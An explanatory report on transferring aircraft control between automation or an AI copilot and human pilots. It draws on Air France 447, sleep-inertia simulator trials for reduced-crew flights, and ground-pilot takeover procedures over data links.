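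Some flying tasks are easier to divide between the pilot and the AI than others. If the AI keeps control of speed and height while the pilot takes the heading to steer around a storm, they will hardly interfere with each other. Speed and height are much harder to separate, because raising the nose slows the aircraft. Even if both do their jobs correctly, a pilot who controls only height can lose speed faster than the AI can restore it with the engines, particularly at cruising altitude, where the engines have little power to spare.

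### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 is a well-documented example of an abrupt hand-off from autopilot to crew. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had just left to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA published its final report in July 2012.

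The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, followed by the automatic throttle. The copilot who was the pilot flying said, "I have the controls," and the other copilot acknowledged it. The exchange between the two humans worked, but the automation had already disconnected without first prompting either pilot to take control. Within two seconds the aircraft had rolled more than eight degrees to the right, with nobody touching the sticks.

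There was no briefing either. The flight control computers' check for blocked probes had worked, but the cockpit displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some protections against stalling, and not the cause. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The pilot monitoring noticed after 11 seconds that the speed readings were lost, then read out the other messages in no clear order. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

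Meanwhile the pilot flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning then came on and stayed on. The pilot flying kept pulling, and within a minute of the disconnection the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

The automation also disengaged only partly. Just before the disconnection, the automatic throttle had reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly. Power then stayed at that setting, 84 percent on the engine gauge, for 13 seconds until a pilot changed it, although level flight needed 95 percent. The flight director, part of the same automation as the autopilot, uses a pair of bars on the main display to show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished and then came back, but they no longer guided the crew to hold the cruising altitude. Shortly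 before the continuous stall warning, they were directing a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed them, partly because guidance that disappears and then returns seems valid again.

The crew then lost track of who was flying. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the pilot monitoring said "controls to the left" and took priority. The pilot flying took priority back almost immediately, without a callout. Late in the descent, about 40 seconds before the recording ended, both pilots were moving their sticks at the same time when the pilot flying said, "go ahead you have the controls".

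Command had also changed hands without anyone saying so. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced copilot in charge, and leadership passed to the other copilot after the autopilot disconnected. A hand-off therefore has to settle who makes decisions as well as who moves the controls.

The crew's flying contributed heavily to the accident, and a better hand-off might not have saved them. But the BEA found that other crews had also doubted their stall warnings and had not applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, so a designer shouldn't expect the next crew to do much better with the same information.

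### The time condition

A hand-off can follow every rule and still come too late. It works only if

detection + alerting + reorientation + first correct action < time until the situation is unrecoverable.

Detection is the time from the start of the problem until a person or system notices it. Alerting is the time it takes to get the new controller's attention. Reorientation, usually the longest of the three, is the time that person needs to understand what is happening.

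Pilots can use up most of the time available for a hand-off just detecting that they need to take over. In an incident that the FAA (2022) cites in its policy on autopilots, nobody had told the crew of an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet that they needed to take over. They noticed failure lights for a navigation system, checked their instruments and discovered that the aircraft was already banking steeply. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered.

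The Flight Safety Foundation reported on a study of 16 pilots in an A320 simulator, in which test pilots took about 23 seconds on average to react to unreliable airspeed, which blocked probes can cause, and airline pilots took about 43. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still recoverable then, but the warning is a sensible deadline because BEA found that the correction needed became firmer with every second. An average airline pilot would have reacted about three seconds before it.

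A hand-off deadline needs to allow for pilots who react more slowly than average. Suppose airline pilots' reaction times follow a bell curve with a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 15 seconds (an invented figure). About 42 percent of pilots would then miss a 46-second deadline, and it would take a 78-second deadline for 99 percent to respond in time. MITRE, an American research organisation, says cockpit designs and training rely on estimates of pilot response times because researchers have measured them mostly in simulators. It has since developed a way to measure them using records from 30 million real flights.

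Designers can shorten the pilot's reorientation by having the system name the fault and avoid startling the pilot. Research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation indicates that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. A spoken offer to hand over control, made while the AI is still flying, should startle a pilot less than an alarm and a sudden roll, though nobody seems to have measured the difference for this failure.

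Lengthening the time available may help more. The deadline was only 46 seconds largely because the pilot flying pulled the nose up. BEA notes that losing speed readings does not endanger the flight as long as pitch, power and speed stay as they were. An AI that held pitch and power at suitable settings could extend the deadline from under a minute to several minutes. It would have to work out the right power rather than keep the last value, or it would repeat the problem of the 84 percent setting.

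It also helps if the pilot can see what the fallback is doing. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes an AI for ships that picks a safe manoeuvre and displays it to an operator on shore, who can override it. Its developers studied what operators needed between the alert and the override, but they ran only five sessions. In a cockpit, the display might be a line of text showing the pitch and power the AI is holding and how long it can continue without help.

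### Blocked probes, three ways

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet, with an AI copilot flying and a single human pilot monitoring, when ice crystals block all three airspeed probes. The times and actions below are invented, but the pitch and power settings come from Air France 447.

In this example of a good hand-off, the three speed readings suddenly fall and disagree, while the engines, the pitch and the satellite position show no change. The AI concludes that the probes have failed. It stops using them, hides the flight director, holds the nose at 2.5 degrees and sets the engines to 95 percent. After two seconds it announces that the airspeed is unreliable, says what it is holding and offers control. By the sixth second the pilot has found the attitude display and read out the pitch and power. The AI adds that all three speed readings are lost, that the aircraft is level and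 that no storm lies directly ahead.

At 20 seconds the pilot takes the stick, presses the button and says, "I have control." The switch moves, the AI stops sending commands and replies, "You have control," and the pilot makes a small correction to keep the wings level. For the next minute the AI monitors pitch, bank and satellite-derived height. When the nose drifts up to five degrees, it calls, "Pitch five, target two and a half." The pilot monitoring on Air France 447 also noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but never gave the pilot flying a figure to aim for.

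That callout also gives the lone pilot the kind of cross-check that Rutten and colleagues consider necessary for equal safety when the speed deviates. It does so only if the AI's data don't come from the frozen probes.

The pilot could reasonably have refused the offer, left the AI holding pitch and power, and worked through the checklist to see whether the speed readings came back. On Air France 447, one reading was valid again after about half a minute, and all three agreed after about a minute. But the AI can't hold fixed settings indefinitely in rough air, and somebody has to decide whether to trust the readings when they return, so the offer should stay open while the pilot works.

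This time the hand-off comes late. The ice builds up slowly and the readings drift apart, so the AI keeps comparing them to find the correct one. Meanwhile it leaves the power at 84 percent and gradually raises the nose to hold altitude, which makes the aircraft lose speed. After 40 seconds the AI stops comparing and offers control, ten seconds before a stall. The pilot does everything correctly, but even a typical test pilot, who takes 23 seconds, would be too slow.

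The hand-off failed even though every rule about offering and accepting control was followed. Diagnosing the fault delayed the AI's response, and the diagnosis had no time limit. A better design would switch to safe settings as soon as the readings disagreed, tell the pilot if the cause was still unclear after a few seconds, and keep diagnosing in the background.

**A misunderstood reply leaves no one flying.** The AI offers control just as an air traffic controller calls on the radio. The pilot says, "OK, I've got it," meaning the radio call. The AI's speech recognition treats this as acceptance, so the AI stops flying. The pilot expects the AI to hold the aircraft steady until they accept control, and turns to write down the new clearance. An aircraft in balance can fly straight for a while, so nothing looks wrong until the air gets rougher and one wing starts to drop.

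A fixed phrase would have helped, and so would a takeover button, since a pilot answering the radio wouldn't press it. If the AI had released control anyway, the confirmation step could still have caught the mistake. After saying "You have control," the AI should have checked for a first stick input within three seconds and, if there was none, sounded an alarm and gone back to holding pitch and power. When an aircraft's bank keeps increasing and nobody is touching the stick, a system can safely treat the pilot as unaware that they are flying.

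The opposite mistake leaves both the pilot and the AI flying. If the AI missed the pilot's acceptance, it would keep correcting the pitch while the pilot did the same. A single switch would let only one set of commands reach the control surfaces, but a pilot whose stick did nothing might well conclude that the controls had failed. The takeover button should therefore always work, whatever stage of the exchange the AI has registered.

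### What to say in five seconds, one minute or ten

At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the AI can say 12 words in five seconds. European rules offer little guidance on what to include. Rutten and colleagues found no EASA rule on the briefings that crews give when pilots swap during long flights. For controlled rest, the guidance asks only for an "adequate" or "appropriate" briefing, without saying what it should contain.

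| Time available | What the briefing should contain | For the blocked probes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | What is wrong and what to do with the controls now | "Airspeed unreliable. Hold pitch two and a half, power ninety-five." |
| 1 minute | The above, plus what changed and when, what has been tried and what it did, which displays not to trust, the nearest danger, and who does what next | All three speeds failed 40 seconds ago; the height is steady; ignore the flight director; the pilot flies and the AI reads the checklist |
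| 10 minutes | The above, plus weather, fuel, clearances, diversion airports, likely failures, decisions still open, and who will make them | More ice is likely for 80 miles; the pilot must choose between turning back and going around it; two airports are within reach |

The five-second version leaves out the cause, because the pilot can hold a pitch and a power setting without knowing about the ice. It also leaves out the readiness check. With so little time, the AI should keep flying while it talks, if it possibly can.

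Under stress, pilots can easily forget the order of events, even over a single minute. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The copilots said that they had lost control and had "tried everything". The captain would have had to question them to learn what had happened and in what order, and there was no time. An AI that had kept a log could have told him in two sentences: "Speeds lost at 2:10. Nose up since then, stall warning for 50 seconds."

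A ten-minute briefing suits a planned change, such as the start of a solo segment. The manufacturers' proposals for eMCO include the state of the aircraft, the route ahead, the procedures for failures and the expected situation at the end. Rutten and colleagues' simulator trials suggested adding a detailed discussion of diversion airports and their weather. Air France 447's planned briefing was fairly good by these standards. It covered the turbulence, the cloud and the reason the aircraft couldn't climb, and BEA found no gap in the information passed on that would have changed what followed. But nobody mentioned that ice crystals could cause the speed readings to be lost, although the airline had told its pilots about earlier incidents. An AI copilot could add the one or two failures that the weather ahead makes more likely, along with the first action for each. A pilot who had heard "if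 the speeds go, hold two and a half degrees" ten minutes earlier would need much less information in the five-second briefing.

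## Handing control to a pilot who has been asleep

Under eMCO, the pilot who takes over may have been asleep a few minutes earlier. EASA counts sleep inertia among the concept's main unsolved problems. In a study it commissioned, Dutch and German aerospace researchers worked out how crews would move in and out of a solo segment and tried the idea in two flight simulators.

### Into the solo segment and back

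Rutten and colleagues describe three transitions.

| Transition | What must be true first | What the briefing covers |
|---|---|---|
| Into the solo segment | The autopilot is engaged, and the crew expects no failure, weather or airspace problem that would end the segment early | State of the aircraft, the flight ahead, procedures for failures, expected situation at the end, diversion airports and their weather |
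| Planned return to two pilots | The resting pilot is awake and has recovered from sleep inertia | State of the aircraft and flight, what happened and what the pilot flying did about it, who does what next |
| Unplanned return | A condition for solo flight has lapsed or the work is too much for one pilot; the pilot flying has finished the urgent actions; the resting pilot has recovered enough | The same, with steps shortened or left out if time is short |

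In a planned return, the resting pilot can read the status pages, the latest weather and the navigation log while waking up, as long as they don't disturb the pilot flying. The two pilots then reconcile their understanding of the flight in the briefing.

An unplanned return is harder because the pilot flying has to deal with the problem, decide whether it justifies waking a colleague, and then explain it. The study could not give exact criteria for when the work becomes too much, since that depends on the flight and on how the pilot feels. Manufacturers say aircraft systems will support the briefings but gave the researchers no details, so nobody outside the companies can judge how much the systems would help.

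### How long it takes to wake up

European guidance gives pilots 20 minutes to recover after a controlled-rest nap of up to 45 minutes, and they should not have control during that time. NLR's *Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members*, which summarises a large study of working crews, reports that controlled rest was effective against fatigue.

An eMCO segment would last about three times as long as that nap, but waking, recovery and the final briefing would take up part of it. If recovery took 35 minutes and the briefing five, a 150-minute segment would leave 110 minutes for rest and a 120-minute segment only 80.

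The 35-minute figure comes from *Duration of sleep inertia*, a review of 70 studies by Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023). In 36 of the 45 studies that looked at duration, the impairment had gone within 35 minutes, so the figure is a typical upper value rather than a limit. A pilot whose sleep inertia lasted 35 minutes would still be impaired for 15 minutes after today's recovery period ended.

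Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024), in *Sleep Inertia in Aviation*, describe recovery from sleep inertia as fast at first and then slower, with full recovery taking what may be an hour or more. In one experiment, people who had been short of sleep for weeks were still below their normal level 70 minutes after waking. Sleep inertia is worst in the middle of the body's night, when many long-haul crews would be using their solo segments. Almost all of this evidence comes from healthy volunteers in laboratories, and hardly any from pilots.

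In 14 of 21 studies, people who had just napped did worse than people who had stayed awake. But in 10 of the 12 studies that kept measuring, the nappers then did better for between half an hour and four hours. Naps of 20 minutes or less cause little sleep inertia, but their benefits don't last as long, and they would leave most of a two-hour segment unused. Caffeine and bright light on waking also seem to reduce sleep inertia. Soldiers who chewed caffeine gum as soon as they woke reacted faster 12 to 18 minutes later than those given a placebo. Nobody had tested these remedies in an aircraft when the review appeared.

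### An engine fire four minutes after waking

The first experiment, described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025), tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. The crews arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat, wearing facial electrodes to record sleep. Every half hour, the captain rated their own sleepiness, workload and boredom.

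For two crews, the segment lasted the planned 150 minutes, and the first officer was woken 20 minutes before the end. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after the announcement. The first two crews had the same engine fire 40 minutes after their segment ended.

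| Average for each group | Planned end (2 crews) | Early end (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| First officer's sleep | 99 minutes | 38 minutes (two pilots measured) |
| Time from waking to the fire | 62 minutes | 4 minutes (two pilots measured) |
| From fire warning to fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| From fire warning to first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| From fire warning to second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
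| From fire warning until it cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent steps took almost the same time in both groups. The large difference in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. The experiment therefore found no effect of sleep inertia on how fast crews handled the fire.

That is weak evidence that there is no effect. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions, but in ten months they recruited only five, and each flew one version. They did no statistical tests because the groups were too small. The conditions were also fairly easy for the sleepers. The two with sleep recordings woke from light sleep, in the morning. When the fire started, the sleepers were already sitting in the cockpit next to a captain who had been awake throughout, and both pilots had a written checklist to follow. The experiment measured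 speed and did not analyse the crews' choice of diversion airport.

In one of the three early-end crews, the first officer didn't feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' tasks. The captain succeeded but reported that it took more effort. One case in three is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 91 percent, so the trial can't show whether it would be rare or usual for the first officer to feel unfit.

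The study also reported high fatigue among the pilots who stayed awake. Its figure of 80 percent of crews means four captains out of five, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 28 to 99 percent. In the two full-length segments, the captains' sleepiness peaked at an average of 8.5 on a nine-point scale, an hour and a half after they began flying alone. Their short night must have contributed, and the experiment did not allow them coffee or food. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so it is unknown how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

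The captains tried not to wake their colleagues, so they moved less than they wanted to and called the cabin and air traffic control less often. One captain suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. After the airport closed, another deliberately worked more slowly to give the first officer time to wake, and later wondered whether that had been safe.

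The early-end crews also said that working together as a crew again was difficult and took longer than usual. They attributed this partly to the first officer's sleepiness and partly to the long absence. The researchers had given them no specific procedure for the briefing, so a better one might help. The crews with a planned ending reported no particular trouble, but there were only two of them.

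### A sick passenger and a double failure

The second experiment tested what happens when two pilots have been apart. In September 2024, nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The other pilot flew while the captain "rested" in a briefing room or coffee bar, so none of the captains had sleep inertia. To simulate it, captains could watch and be briefed but could not act or take part in decisions for 15 minutes after the call to return.

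In the first scenario, off the coast of Portugal, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. Ten minutes later the passenger was unconscious, then seemed to recover, and finally needed a hospital urgently. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the obvious place to land. Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second report. The other five waited until the final report, when they had to divert.

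The individual ratings that Rutten and colleagues collected only partly support the finding that pilots who called early had a lower workload. While the pilots were officially alone, the median rating for mental demand was 2.5 out of 10 among the early callers and 4.2 among the late ones. But both averages were 3.9, because one early caller chose a very close airport, had to rush the descent and gave a rating of 8.5. Once the captain was back on duty, the early callers reported more mental demand than the late ones, with averages of 5.9 and 2.6. That may be because they still had more of the emergency to deal with. Calling early probably helps, but a sample of nine pilots is too small to prove it.

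One of the late callers turned towards Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The crew found the mistake only when the pilot explained the situation to the captain and they went through the decision together. The captain had been back in their seat for about five minutes by then, so having a second person in the cockpit was not enough to catch the error. The crew diverted to Faro instead and lost only a few minutes. In another crew, the returning captain missed an official notice about Lisbon airport and at first chose to go there.

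In the second scenario, over the North Atlantic, one hydraulic system overheated and triggered an amber caution with a chime. The crews' checklist gave this as a reason to end the segment, and all nine pilots called the captain within a few minutes. When the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system failed. The pilot flying had to do the checklists for both failures alone.

All nine switched off the correct pumps. But the median rating for mental demand was 7.9, compared with 3.0 in the passenger scenario, and two pilots gave the maximum of 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because another warning came on. Three crews calculated their landing distance without the engines' thrust reversers, which still worked. That ruled out every nearby runway and left London, about an hour further away, although the aircraft's instructions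 were to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't establish whether those crews had forgotten the reversers or wanted the extra margin.

Several pilots said the A350's automation made the failures manageable and that an older Airbus would have been much harder. eMCO may therefore work less well in other aircraft than these results suggest.

### Why pilots don't sit and wait

In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule. Captains calculated landing distances, entered routes, took part in decisions and in one case called a medical hotline. The researchers had decided not to stop them. The rule was easier to break because the captains were actually wide awake. But the A320 pilots, who had slept, also found their 20-minute wait artificial, and suggested that talking to each other might speed up recovery.

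The rule requires a captain who is responsible for the flight to watch a colleague struggle. It also leaves the other pilot to choose between acting alone and waiting for the captain. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying started a diversion without waiting, and the crew later changed four of those decisions. Other pilots waited. After both hydraulic systems failed, one of them kept flying towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, so that the captain could take part in the decision. An airliner covers about 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so waiting can determine where it lands.

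The eMCO concept also applies the rule inconsistently. Under its assumptions, the pilot flying may send the resting pilot to fight a fire straight away, even if the resting pilot still has sleep inertia.

People are bad at judging their own fitness, which is a problem for the alternative several pilots suggested, letting them decide for themselves when they are fit. Fischer and colleagues found in their review that, in 23 of 30 studies, how sleepy people felt didn't match how well they performed. Sauvet and colleagues describe volunteers who did worse on an attention test after a 30-minute nap at night than before it, yet rated their own performance as better. The A350 captains also rated their awareness of the situation higher while they were only watching than after they had rejoined the work, with medians of 46.9 and 38.6 in the hydraulic scenario. They may have understood the failure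 quickly, or not yet known what they had missed.

A pilot who says they aren't fit, like the first officer in the A320, should be believed, but a pilot who says they are fit should have to show it. Researchers already use reaction tests that take three to five minutes, and a pilot could do one during recovery and compare the score with their usual one. But a good score wouldn't prove that the pilot could make decisions such as choosing an airport. Only two of the 70 studies in the review tested decision-making. In one, most of the impairment had gone after 20 minutes. In the other, a military exercise, eight of the ten people who had just been woken failed the task, although they were also short of sleep and were tested at the worst time of night.

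Rutten and colleagues recommend guidelines on which information and decisions a waking pilot can safely handle. Under such guidelines, the pilot might read displays aloud at once, check simple entries after a few minutes, and help make decisions or take control only later. Pilots seem more likely to follow guidelines that give them something useful to do.

### Fifteen seconds to put on a mask

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves no time for any of this. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, the time in which they can still act sensibly. The pilot flying has to put on an oxygen mask before doing anything else, and the sleeping pilot has to wake up and do the same. The times below are invented.

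| Step for the sleeping pilot | Alert on waking | Slowed by sleep inertia |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm wakes them | 4 s | 4 s |
| They realise they need oxygen | 6 s | 12 s |
| They find the mask and put it on | 5 s | 10 s |
| Total | 15 s | 26 s |

At the lower limit, even the alert pilot has no time to spare, and the slower one would take too long. Rutten and colleagues say it is unclear whether a waking pilot could manage in 15 seconds.

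An eMCO aircraft is assumed to start an emergency descent by itself, but the pilots would still need oxygen masks. At 6,000 feet a minute, the aircraft would lose only 1,500 feet in the first 15 seconds and would need about four minutes to reach 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without a mask. The resting pilot could either stay put with a mask on or come forward with a portable one, but either way the pilot flying would be alone for the most dangerous part.

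Pilots on long flights already sleep in bunks at cruising altitude, but two others remain at the controls. Under eMCO, if the cabin loses pressure and the sleeper passes out, the flight depends on one person having put on a mask correctly. A pilot on controlled rest is better placed than one in a bunk, because they are in their own seat, with a mask in reach and a colleague who can shake them. Designers could reduce the danger by having the cabin pressure sensor set off the alarm in the rest area without waiting for the pilot flying to press a call button, and by putting a mask where the sleeper can find it in the dark.

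### What an AI copilot could do in the meantime

The crews' mistakes suggest where an AI copilot might help, although neither experiment included one. The AI would first need to keep the aircraft stable until the second pilot is fit for duty, which could take more than half an hour. The A350 pilots considered a working autopilot essential after the double hydraulic failure.

The AI could also prepare a summary for the returning pilot. One captain asked for a box on the main display that described the situation. For the crew that turned towards Lisbon, it might have read, "Passenger needs hospital. Lisbon closed, crosswind. Now flying to Lisbon." Seeing those facts together could have exposed the mistake before the briefing. A groggy pilot could reread the summary on the screen. It would also give the pilot a source other than the colleague's account, which can bias the pilot towards the same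 diagnosis, as Rutten and colleagues point out.

Better still, the AI could cross-check the awake pilot before the second one returns. It could warn the pilot as soon as they selected a closed airport, point out that the autopilot was off, or question a landing calculation that left out working thrust reversers. The A350 pilots wanted similar help, including suggested diversion airports and automatic checks before irreversible actions. Some errors would be harder to catch. The crew that rushed down to the nearest airport hadn't fully considered its limited medical care. They had sent a message asking about it but never looked for the reply. An AI could have reminded them to look, but weighing a quick landing against a better hospital takes more judgement.

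Finally, the AI could decide when to wake the resting pilot. First officers said they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, and some worried that if airlines relied on solo segments to extend working hours, ending one early might mean landing short of the destination. Nobody hesitated for long when the criterion was a chime and an amber light, but when it was a passenger who might be seriously ill, their calls were more than 20 minutes apart. If the crew agreed on the criteria before the segment and the AI applied them, no one would have to feel responsible for disturbing a colleague. The criteria would have to be fairly strict, though, because every unnecessary call cuts short the resting pilot's sleep and leaves the crew with a second tired pilot.

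## Handing control to a ground pilot, and evidence from cars

A single pilot has no colleague aboard to wake, so human help has to come from a ground copilot over a data link. *Modelling Distributed Crewing in Commercial Aircraft with STAMP* (Revell, Allison and colleagues, 2018) argues for ground stations partly because the ground pilot is already awake and has plenty of oxygen if the cabin loses pressure. But the link can fail during a hand-off, leaving both pilots unsure who is flying.

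### One person, several aircraft

A ground copilot saves money only by supporting more than one aircraft. SAFELAND, a European project, planned for one operator to support several aircraft in cruise, when pilots have little to do. Each departure and arrival would have a dedicated operator. If a pilot collapses in cruise, the cruise operator takes control and then passes the aircraft to a stand-by operator, who lands it.

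Estimates of how many aircraft one person can watch differ widely. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *The Training of Operators in Single Pilot Operations*, put the number at 30 for the "super dispatcher" in the NASA scheme described earlier. Tests of people supervising highly automated aircraft suggest smaller numbers. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots could supervise four uncrewed aircraft even in complex situations. A consultant who heard NASA researchers present their tests told Aerospace America that more than four would be "problematic", though one of the researchers cautioned that the results may not apply to every kind of operation. In 2026, NASA and the aircraft developer Wisk simulated one supervisor with three autonomous aircraft. They measured response times and workload, but AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous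 Aircraft* gives no results.

These figures don't necessarily conflict, because monitoring 30 normal flights that each have a pilot aboard is much less work than being the only human in charge of four flights. For an airline, the more important number is how many ground pilots are free when something goes wrong.

### A takeover from the ground

The table shows one way to hand off control. It follows the earlier rule that nobody releases control until someone else has accepted it, and adds checks that two people in a cockpit don't need.

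| Step | What happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The pilot asks for help, or a monitor signals incapacitation and the ground pilot calls the cockpit to check | If nobody answers, the ground pilot treats the pilot as incapacitated |
| Identity check | The aircraft's computers verify the ground station's digital credentials, and the ground pilot confirms the flight number | The aircraft rejects the station's commands |
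| Link check | Both ends measure delay and lost messages on the main and backup links | The onboard automation keeps flying while the station tries another link |
| Aircraft state | The ground pilot receives the position, height, autopilot settings, faults, fuel and latest clearance, and matches the station's controls to the aircraft's | Control stays where it is |
| Control | The ground pilot accepts, the aircraft's computers switch to ground commands and report the change, and the ground pilot tells air traffic control | The aircraft returns to a default controller |

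SAFELAND's checklist for the ground operator is shorter. The operator contacts the aircraft, confirms that the pilot is incapacitated, takes control, checks the state of the aircraft, declares an emergency and tells air traffic control that the ground has control. Taking control before checking the aircraft's state saves time, but any mismatch between the ground station's settings and the aircraft's takes effect at once.

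The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried this procedure in a simulator with five airline pilots as ground operators and five air traffic controllers. *Evaluation of operating procedures for single pilot incapacitation*, by Martins, Lieb and colleagues, describes two runs for each pair. The pilot aboard collapsed while approaching Düsseldorf in one run and at 33,000 feet over Hungary in the other, where the cruise operator was also supporting four other aircraft.

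The controllers found the work much like any other emergency. The pilots rated the procedures and hand-off briefing well, but four of the five felt they were not fully in control of the aircraft. Three worried about handling the emergency without a second pilot and suggested adding another operator on the ground. That would help with cross-checking but reduce the savings. Pilots also wanted a camera or microphone in the cockpit, because they couldn't learn enough about their colleague's condition from an alert alone.

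The trial shows that the procedure is workable if the link is reliable, the weather is good, a system detects incapacitation and the aircraft can land itself. The researchers assumed all four conditions. With five pilots and mostly questionnaire data, they couldn't measure how often a takeover would fail.

### Joining a flight already in trouble

A ground pilot may know nothing about an aircraft until it calls for help. NASA tested how much this matters in a study with 35 commercial pilots, *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2015). The study compared pilots who had been looking after ten aircraft, including the one that called, with pilots who had not seen that aircraft before they joined. The emergencies included a lost hydraulic pump and a critically ill passenger, and each flight had to divert.

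Workload during the emergency did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the share of questions about the flight that pilots answered correctly. Pilots who joined with no prior knowledge of the flight answered in 5.0 seconds on average. Those who had watched the aircraft without speaking to its captain took 6.7 seconds, and those who had also spoken to the captain took 5.4. Prior knowledge had a drawback as well as a benefit, because some pilots who had been looking after several aircraft confused the problems of one with those of another.

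This is encouraging for having a specialist wait until needed, but the ground pilots joined a healthy captain who could explain the problem, they had a fast link, and the runs ended before landing. An unconscious captain couldn't brief the ground pilot, and an aborted landing would leave much less time to catch up.

Distance also makes it harder for each pilot to know what the other is doing. Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* summarises an earlier NASA simulation in which pilots worked either side by side or in separate rooms with an open microphone. They flew about equally well, but the separated crews were confused about each other's actions much more often. NASA then gave both pilots a touch panel showing who was flying, who was handling the radio and who was changing the speed, heading and height. Each pilot's own responsibilities lit up green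 at their station. Pilots found the panel useful, and an AI copilot could appear on it as a third crew member.

A ground operator controlling several aircraft also has to decide which ones to hand over. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, posed this question to 13 pilots, controllers and dispatchers in a discussion exercise on uncrewed cargo aircraft. The pilots generally preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over the healthy ones, because an emergency takes longer to explain. They made an exception when a healthy aircraft was in busy airspace near an airport and the troubled one was in cruise.

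SAFELAND does the reverse by passing the emergency to a stand-by operator. NASA's simulation suggests that a newcomer can cope, but SAFELAND's method requires two transfers of control within minutes, and each one can go wrong. The experts in the discussion exercise showed little support for using stand-by pilots, because the pilots would be idle most of the time. They also couldn't agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one remote pilot to the next. An airline would have to settle this in advance, or two people could each reasonably think the other was responsible for the flight.

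### Why the last message is always in doubt

Suppose the ground pilot sends, "Ready to take control," and the aircraft replies, "You have control." If the aircraft stops flying itself as soon as it has replied, and the reply is lost, nobody is flying. If the aircraft instead waits for the ground pilot to acknowledge the reply, and that acknowledgement is lost, the ground pilot thinks they have control while the aircraft is still flying itself. Adding another acknowledgement doesn't solve the problem, because its sender has no confirmation that it arrived.

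Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must send messengers through enemy territory to agree on when to attack. No fixed number of messages can solve it. If some exchange guaranteed agreement even when any message could be lost, there would be a shortest such exchange. Its last message might not arrive, so both sides would have to act correctly without it. Dropping that message would then leave a shorter exchange that still worked, which is a contradiction.

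Repeating a message makes it less likely to be lost. If the link loses one message in 100 at random, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in a million. In practice, though, losses often happen together, because a failed antenna or a gap in satellite coverage can block every copy.

Designers can limit the consequences of a lost link by putting a time limit on the ground pilot's control and choosing a default controller to take over when it expires. For example, each message from the ground station could renew the ground pilot's control for ten seconds. If ten seconds pass without a message, the aircraft rejects further ground commands and returns control to the pilot aboard if that pilot is fit, and otherwise to the onboard automation.

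The ground station should count its ten seconds from when it *sent* the last message that the aircraft acknowledged. The aircraft counts from when it *received* that message, which is slightly later, so the station stops sending commands before the aircraft stops accepting them. The ground and the default controller therefore never both have control. In the short gap before the default controller takes over, the autopilot holds the last settings.

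Even with the time limit, the ground pilot may not know whether the aircraft is following the last command. If the link fails just after the ground pilot orders a descent to 10,000 feet, air traffic control would have to keep other aircraft clear of both the original altitude and 10,000 feet until radar showed whether the aircraft was descending. Air traffic controllers also need to know in advance what the default controller will do. If the pilot on board is incapacitated, the default controller must be able to land the aircraft, so having a ground pilot doesn't remove the need for highly capable automation.

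### Delay and busy operators

Even a working link can be too slow for hand-flying. Martins and colleagues cite a round-trip delay of about 1.7 seconds through a geostationary satellite. On Air France 447, the aircraft rolled more than eight degrees within two seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. With that delay, a ground pilot would have barely seen the roll begin before it reached that angle, and any correction would have arrived even later. People who steer with such a delay also tend to overcorrect, because they keep adding input before they can see its effect.

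SAFELAND therefore gave ground operators no stick or throttle. They sent a heading, height or speed for the autopilot to follow. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) compares ways to drive a car remotely. In one similar to SAFELAND's, the operator draws a path for the car to follow instead of steering it, which reduces the effects of delay to a minimum. Satellites in low orbits would shorten the delay for aircraft, but a ground pilot who works through the autopilot can't take over if it fails. In NASA's double generator failure, which disabled the autopilot, a ground copilot could have read the checklist but not flown the approach.

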